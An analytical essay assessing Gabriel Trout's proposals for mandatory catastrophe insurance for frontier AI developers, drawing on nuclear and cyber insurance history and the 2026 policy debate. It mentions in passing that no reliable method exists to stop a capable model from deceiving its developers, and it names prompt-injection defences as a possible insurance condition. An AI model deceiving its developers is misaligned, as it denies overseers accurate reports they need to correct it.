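ANI's members also had little at stake. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the worst single accident in 1980 would have cost the pool $460 million in property and liability claims, half of it reinsured abroad. The other half was about 4% of a year's profits for the American insurers they examined, and far less than 1% of their net worth. Most of the 1979 annual reports they read from ANI's members barely mentioned Three Mile Island, and often gave more attention to hurricanes and tornadoes.

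Policy limits kept insurers' exposure small. The history published by American Nuclear Insurers lists a series of increases from the original $60 million, but they did not keep up with inflation. The 1957 limit was worth roughly $535 million in 2019 prices, more than the $450 million available in 2020. Trout finds it somewhat reassuring that insurers have been keeping more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence in their estimates. But they have never had to price the far larger losses above their limit, so their profits are weak evidence of how they would price $200 billion of AI cover.

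The shared payments that Congress introduced in 1975 exposed reactor owners to much more of the cost of a disaster. This should have given them a reason to watch one another, but Trout notes that they built no effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. He suspects this is because owners make the shared payments only after an accident. That supports his preference for premiums paid in advance, although the shock of a real accident may have mattered more than either form of payment.

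Public regulation changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better emergency procedures, clearer control rooms and changes to backup cooling systems. Taylor reported that one of those systems, which supplies water when the main pumps fail, became 5 to 100 times more reliable. INPO's inspections, training programmes and efforts to reduce emergency shutdowns also helped. Taylor, who did not discuss insurance, thought the NRC's closer oversight was a major reason for the improvement but wrote that the shares due to the NRC, INPO and individual utilities "cannot be measured".

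INPO's success also depended on the NRC. When INPO wanted to remove the leaders of the utility in Rees's account, it took its warnings to the NRC, which could revoke the company's licence. Trout acknowledges that the threat of government action helped keep self-regulation effective. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence for combining private inspection with a strong public regulator, but much weaker evidence for insurance by itself.

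### What would be different about AI

Nuclear insurers inspect reactors, which stay in one place and change slowly. An engineer can return to the same reactor for decades, and what they learn at one plant often applies to others of similar design. AI developers release new models every few months, and their customers connect them to tools and data that the developer may never see. An inspector who examines a model in January might learn little about the version that customers are using in June.

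Causal risk-modelling was difficult even for reactors. GAO, the audit office of Congress, advised the NRC not to base its decisions mainly on such models, because there had been too few accidents to test them against. Chernick and colleagues left foreign reactors out of their data partly because differences in technology and regulation might have distorted the results. An AI insurer would have to make predictions about systems that differ from their predecessors more than foreign reactors differed from American ones, and about criminals who misuse those systems. Trout accepts that insurers find it harder to reduce losses when technology changes quickly or when people cause harm on purpose.

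AI has some advantages for an insurer. Engineers can run thousands of dangerous tests on a copy of a model, which nobody could do with a working reactor. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an insurer could study each one closely. Trout's contacts in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million already get disproportionate attention.

The most important difference may be that AI has no licensing agency. A reactor cannot legally operate without the NRC's permission, so an operator that ignored its insurer or INPO would still have to satisfy the agency. An AI insurer could refuse to cover a reckless developer, but the refusal would stop the developer only if the government enforced the insurance requirement.

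### Lessons from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use cyber insurance to predict how AI insurance would work. Cyber insurance is arguably a closer parallel than nuclear insurance, since it also covers fast-changing software and deliberate attacks. According to Trout, they argue that insurers would struggle to judge how safe a particular AI company's technology was, and would set premiums mainly by things they could easily check, such as the company's size and the industries that use its products.

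Cyber insurers have been profitable overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and then returned to normal. He admits that these totals do not show whether insurers can tell a careful client from a careless one. Insurers also stayed profitable partly by excluding many catastrophes from their policies, which Trout's mandate would not allow.

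Trout replies that crude prices can still be useful. They would not reward a developer for testing its models more thoroughly, but if premiums rose with the scale of its operations, it would have a reason to grow more slowly or release fewer products. This could be beneficial if, as he suspects, AI activity is already too high. But the benefit would be much smaller than the one he described in his 2024 paper, where he expected insurance to direct money into safer design.

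He adds that insurers can refuse to sell a policy unless the client takes certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, which makes people prove their identity in more than one way when they log in. An AI insurer might require defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The insurer then doesn't need to calculate an exact price, but it must know which precautions work. Multi-factor authentication was already proven when insurers began to require it. Nobody has an equally reliable way to stop a very capable model from deceiving its developers, so requiring them to prevent deception might create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

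In his survey of other disasters, Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even if they are unsure how likely those dangers are, but badly with dangers they have never considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices dramatically. Trout points out that governments and markets didn't see the attacks coming either, but an insurance requirement would still offer the least protection against AI accidents that nobody has thought of.

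### Private oversight and public regulation

Some critics fear that private oversight would displace public regulation. If insurers appeared to have AI safety under control, lawmakers might see less need to fund an agency or hire technical experts. Trout calls this a "very warranted concern" and says it deserves a paper of its own.

Trout argues that private and public oversight can support each other. Insurers and agencies could share data on accidents, and insurers could try out safety rules before the government made them compulsory, as happened with airbags. Nuclear insurance fits this description. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023) treats it as a partnership between the federal government, insurers and power companies.

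The government was regulating reactors before private companies had any to insure, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) arrived more than twenty years later. With AI, insurers might come first. They would then lack the kind of public regulator that made private oversight effective in the nuclear industry, and their presence could make lawmakers slower to create one. Trout says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. The nuclear record suggests the stronger conclusion that insurers may have little effect on safety without a capable regulator.

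## How the paper has been cited and how Trout developed it

The 2024 paper has most clearly influenced Trout's own later work. He still wants developers to insure against catastrophes, but his main reasons have changed. He now suggests policies of about $2 billion or more, whereas his original example used $200 billion.

### Citations and similar proposals

Trout cites the paper in two footnotes at the start of his December 2025 article. One lists recent work on insurers as regulators of AI, including Schwarcz and Wolff's article and a paper by Lukasz Szpruch and co-authors on insuring businesses that use AI. The other lists market-based alternatives to ordinary regulation, such as tax incentives for safer AI. In both, Trout places the paper in a debate without relying on its arguments. Because these are self-citations, they do not show that the paper influenced anyone else.

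Schwarcz and Weil, who each dispute part of Trout's approach, commented on his 2025 article. Markus Anderljung, who with two co-authors had suggested a Price-Anderson model for AI that Weil criticised, gave Trout early guidance. Their help doesn't imply that they agree with Trout, and he and they may have influenced each other's ideas.

Several people have made similar proposals, but the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since anyone could have started from the Price-Anderson Act. The closest proposal, Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025), would also require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would back reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against the most extreme events. In the current nuclear system for large reactors, by contrast, the industry pool pays for the largest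 losses, and there is no longer a federal indemnity.

Benjamin Gil Friedman's plan, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs, is more like the nuclear pool. Developers would share the part of a catastrophic loss that the responsible company couldn't pay, which would give them a reason to watch one another. Friedman thinks they might form mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Trout cites Friedman when he recommends a mutual. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that sharing losses would be enough to make developers watch one another, because shared payments alone did not lead reactor owners to do so.

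Other writers have looked to different industries. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* takes car insurance as its model. Car insurers fund independent crash ratings and want them to be accurate because they pay the claims. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers encourage local governments to adopt model codes, which are template rules. Insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces the codes and set prices accordingly, so governments almost always adopt them. Insurers in both examples have many policyholders and frequent losses to learn from, which an insurer of AI catastrophes would lack.

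AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds for risks too large for ordinary insurance. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose the money they put in if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could raise far more capital than insurers have, but they would need a precise definition of the disaster, as Trout's CAIO does.

### A test for when insurance reduces harm

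In a 2025 article, Trout wrote that supporters and sceptics of regulation by insurance, "myself included", had mostly been collecting examples, as his 2024 paper did with nuclear power. The article instead offers a two-step test.

The first step is to ask why uninsured companies take too little care and whether an insurer could correct this. The second is to ask whether the insurer would make enough effort to outweigh moral hazard.

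At the first step, Trout finds many problems besides the judgment-proof problem and the winner's curse. Safety research is expensive, and a developer that pays for it shares the benefits with its rivals. Developers also gain an advantage in the race for customers by releasing early. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company taking the risk bears only part of that harm. Many founders are probably also overconfident.

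These problems are worst when an accident would harm strangers. A company whose chatbot invents refund policies will annoy its customers and may lose them. If its model helped someone poison a city's water supply, most of the victims might never have used the product, so the company would have had little warning from the market.

This broader list restores the case for insuring rich developers, because a company with enough money to pay for a disaster can still underestimate the chance of causing one. But the new reasons are harder to verify than the old one, which anyone can check by comparing a company's assets with the possible damages. Deciding whether a company is overconfident takes judgment.

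The second step depends on the type of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on how much competition the insurer faces. When insurers enter a new market, they usually sell small policies, do little modelling and use the claims they receive to work out what to charge. They cannot safely do this with catastrophes, so they tend not to insure them. Trout's examples are nuclear power in the 1950s and terrorism after 2001. In both cases, insurers would offer cover only after the government intervened, and they then made a serious effort to model the risk.

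Trout also gives a new argument for strict liability. Under negligence law, courts tend to judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering every developer could therefore save money by keeping the industry's standards low. If it paid for research that revealed a better precaution, courts might start to expect that precaution from all its clients. The insurer would help the worst developers catch up but have less reason to help the best ones improve. Strict liability removes the incentive to keep standards low, because the insurer pays for the harm however common the developer's practices were.

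In the 2024 paper, Trout predicted that insurers would lobby for stricter rules. In 2025, he considered the danger that they would instead lobby to limit their clients' liability. He argued that lawyers for injured people counterbalance lawyers for insurers, that courts often award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. These points make the danger seem smaller, but they don't support his original prediction.

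### Two kinds of insurance mandate

Trout uses the test to compare a law that would require many companies to carry a little insurance with one that would require a few companies to carry a lot.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent product accidents | Named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
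| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophe exclusions | Allowed | Banned for the named catastrophes |
| Permitted insurers | Any, including pure captives | Financially strong insurers, but no pure captives |
| Result Trout expects | Several competing insurers that do little for safety | One specialised insurer that studies catastrophes |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for the business, and some might charge too little to win customers and collect data. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, catastrophes would be one small part of a large portfolio, and he doubts anyone would build an institution to study them.

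The largest technology companies would also avoid outside scrutiny by using pure captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent. If Microsoft's captive insured Microsoft, the premium would stay within the corporate group. The captive would have little reason to challenge its parent's view of the risk, and rival developers would gain nothing from its research.

Trout prefers the narrow mandate and offers two ways to supply the insurance. Developers could form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool that usually exists only where the ordinary market has failed. He expects the association to charge more and do less to prevent losses than a mutual would, so the threat of one should encourage developers to cooperate.

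A mutual would have advantages over a captive. Each developer would be paying for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to object to dangerous practices, as well as the expertise to recognise them. But the members might also overlook the same risks. If every leading developer trusted its own safety tests, a mutual run by those developers would probably accept them too. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating to help it resist pressure to charge too little, although the rating agency would also have to judge an unfamiliar risk.

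The small number of potential members is another difficulty. Shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and can spread one loss across thousands of vessels, while an AI mutual might have five members. Without reinsurance, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million on average. Large developers could afford that, but the arrangement would spread the risk much less than ordinary insurance does.

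In the 2025 proposal, Trout still favours strict and exclusive liability, but he now presents the liability cap as an option that would lower premiums at some risk of moral hazard. Lawmakers could therefore adopt the narrow mandate without the cap, which is the part of the nuclear bargain that Weil finds most objectionable.

He adds that insurers could be required to search regularly for new threats, a requirement modelled on a provision in the federal terrorism insurance programme. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, makes a similar case. The government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It could start before Congress agrees on a mandate and would show how much insurers' estimates differ.

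### What insurers would charge and how much they would cover

A few insurers might sell a $300 million policy against AI catastrophes. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that the annual premium would be 6% to 10% of the cover, or $18 million to $30 million. At the typical rates he gives for cyber insurance, the same cover would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million.

Ignoring expenses and profit, a 6% premium would cover a full-policy claim about every 17 years, and a 10% premium would cover one every ten years. The insurers may think disasters are less likely than that. Trout says early prices for a new risk also reflect uncertainty about the danger and about what the policy covers. His figures come from private conversations, so they are rough indications of what insurers might charge, not offers.

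Trout expects the insurance market to fail much above $500 million. His preferred minimum is $2 billion, four times that amount and four times what American nuclear insurers provide for one site after nearly 70 years in the business. He intends the shortage to push developers into a mutual. If the mandate took effect before the mutual or association was ready, no frontier developer could comply. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory".

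The $2 billion figure is a minimum amount of insurance, while the $200 billion figure was an example of a liability cap that insurance would match. The two are not exactly comparable, but a hundredfold reduction in cover still seriously weakens the original financial argument. In the earlier worked example, halving the risk of a disaster saved the developer $100 million a year in premiums, enough to justify a $60 million safety programme. With $2 billion of cover, it would save only $1 million in premiums. Even including the $25 million reduction in the expected loss of the developer's own assets, the total saving would be $26 million, far less than the programme's cost.

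The $2 billion would also compensate victims of a $500 billion disaster for only 0.4% of the damage. Something like Friedman's shared liability or a government backstop would have to provide the rest, and the 2025 article leaves the design of a backstop to later research.

The smaller sum could still achieve Trout's newer aim of creating a specialised institution. The limit has to be large enough, compared with the insurer's resources, that the insurer has to take the risk seriously. Its size compared with the developer's resources matters less. The insurer could then demand safety measures as a condition of cover, even if the premium gave developers little reason to adopt them. This is a reasonable argument for compulsory inspection, but it relies much less on prices than the 2024 paper did.

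### From catastrophic accidents to everyday AI agents

Trout's 2026 work has a broader audience and a more commercial purpose. In January, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) described an emerging market in which some insurers were excluding AI risks and start-ups were hoping to cover them. According to a note with the article, he finished the research before joining AIUC, which didn't fund it.

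The most detailed of the new works is a July report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Its 37 authors include four people from AIUC, several from insurers and brokers, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Weil, Szpruch and Anderljung are also among them. According to the report, its authors don't necessarily endorse all its claims, so the report is not evidence that Weil has accepted Trout's position.

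Most of the report concerns AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human supervision, and the businesses that use them. Insurers already cover many of these risks unintentionally, because older cyber and liability policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues believe explicit cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and model catastrophes together. Their employers could profit from this market, and the forecast depends on a great deal of cooperation between competitors.

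They also propose a way to set prices without a long record of claims. Insurers would test an agent before covering it and use its scores in place of past losses. This turns the 2024 paper's idea of causal risk-modelling into something an insurer could start doing now. The method still requires the scores to predict real losses, which insurers can confirm only as claims arrive. By then the agents may have changed. The authors estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months.

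Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. The report recommends that insurers exclude such losses from ordinary business policies for now. This makes commercial sense, but it would leave businesses uninsured against the kind of failure that could become a catastrophe. For the most extreme risks, the report suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. The 2024 proposal remains as one part of a plan meant mainly to make businesses confident enough to use AI.

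*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which Dattani (2026) wrote with Trout and Rune Kvist, made the mutual the main subject again in September. They argued that ordinary liability law would not be enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of expert investigations into what went wrong. A mutual would enforce standards and have developers review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. This is closer to the role of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, than to that of the industry's liability insurer.

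All three authors work for AIUC, which could gain business if developers or their customers needed more insurance. That is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake, but not to dismiss the argument, which Trout was already making in 2024.

Another article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. The example shows that a mutual can spread a precaution that works. Frontier AI developers have no precaution as dependable as brick, so a mutual for them would have to put much more of its effort into research.

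### The policy debate in late 2026

Anthropic similarly warned investors about the limits of insurance when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

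The warning is consistent with what insurers told Trout, but companies use these filings to list almost anything that could hurt investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's filing also mentions "existential risks to humanity". The warning is therefore better evidence that Anthropic sees a possible gap in its insurance than that insurers have refused to fill it.

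The filing also shows how quickly the judgment-proof argument can go out of date. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought Anthropic might survive an unexpected $20 billion bill by raising more money. By October 2026 the company had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It also had about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, so it couldn't spend all that cash on damages. Still, a $2 billion policy would equal only about 1.5% of its cash.

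The Trump administration was promoting liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported Bessent's view that the government should not act as a "liability shield" for these companies.

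Bessent and Trout agree that developers should pay for the harm they cause. But a liability cap would be hard to reconcile with Bessent's opposition to exemptions, and a government backstop might be too. Compulsory insurance would also be a new rule, and Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

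Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how courts should divide the blame between the developer and the business using its model. Trout's proposal for strict and exclusive liability would resolve both questions for catastrophes, but Congress or the states would have to enact it.

The administration's position may also be changing. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company and so a weak source, says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This could give insurers more of the data they need, but it would not by itself prevent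 victims from suing, because regulatory penalties are separate from compensation.
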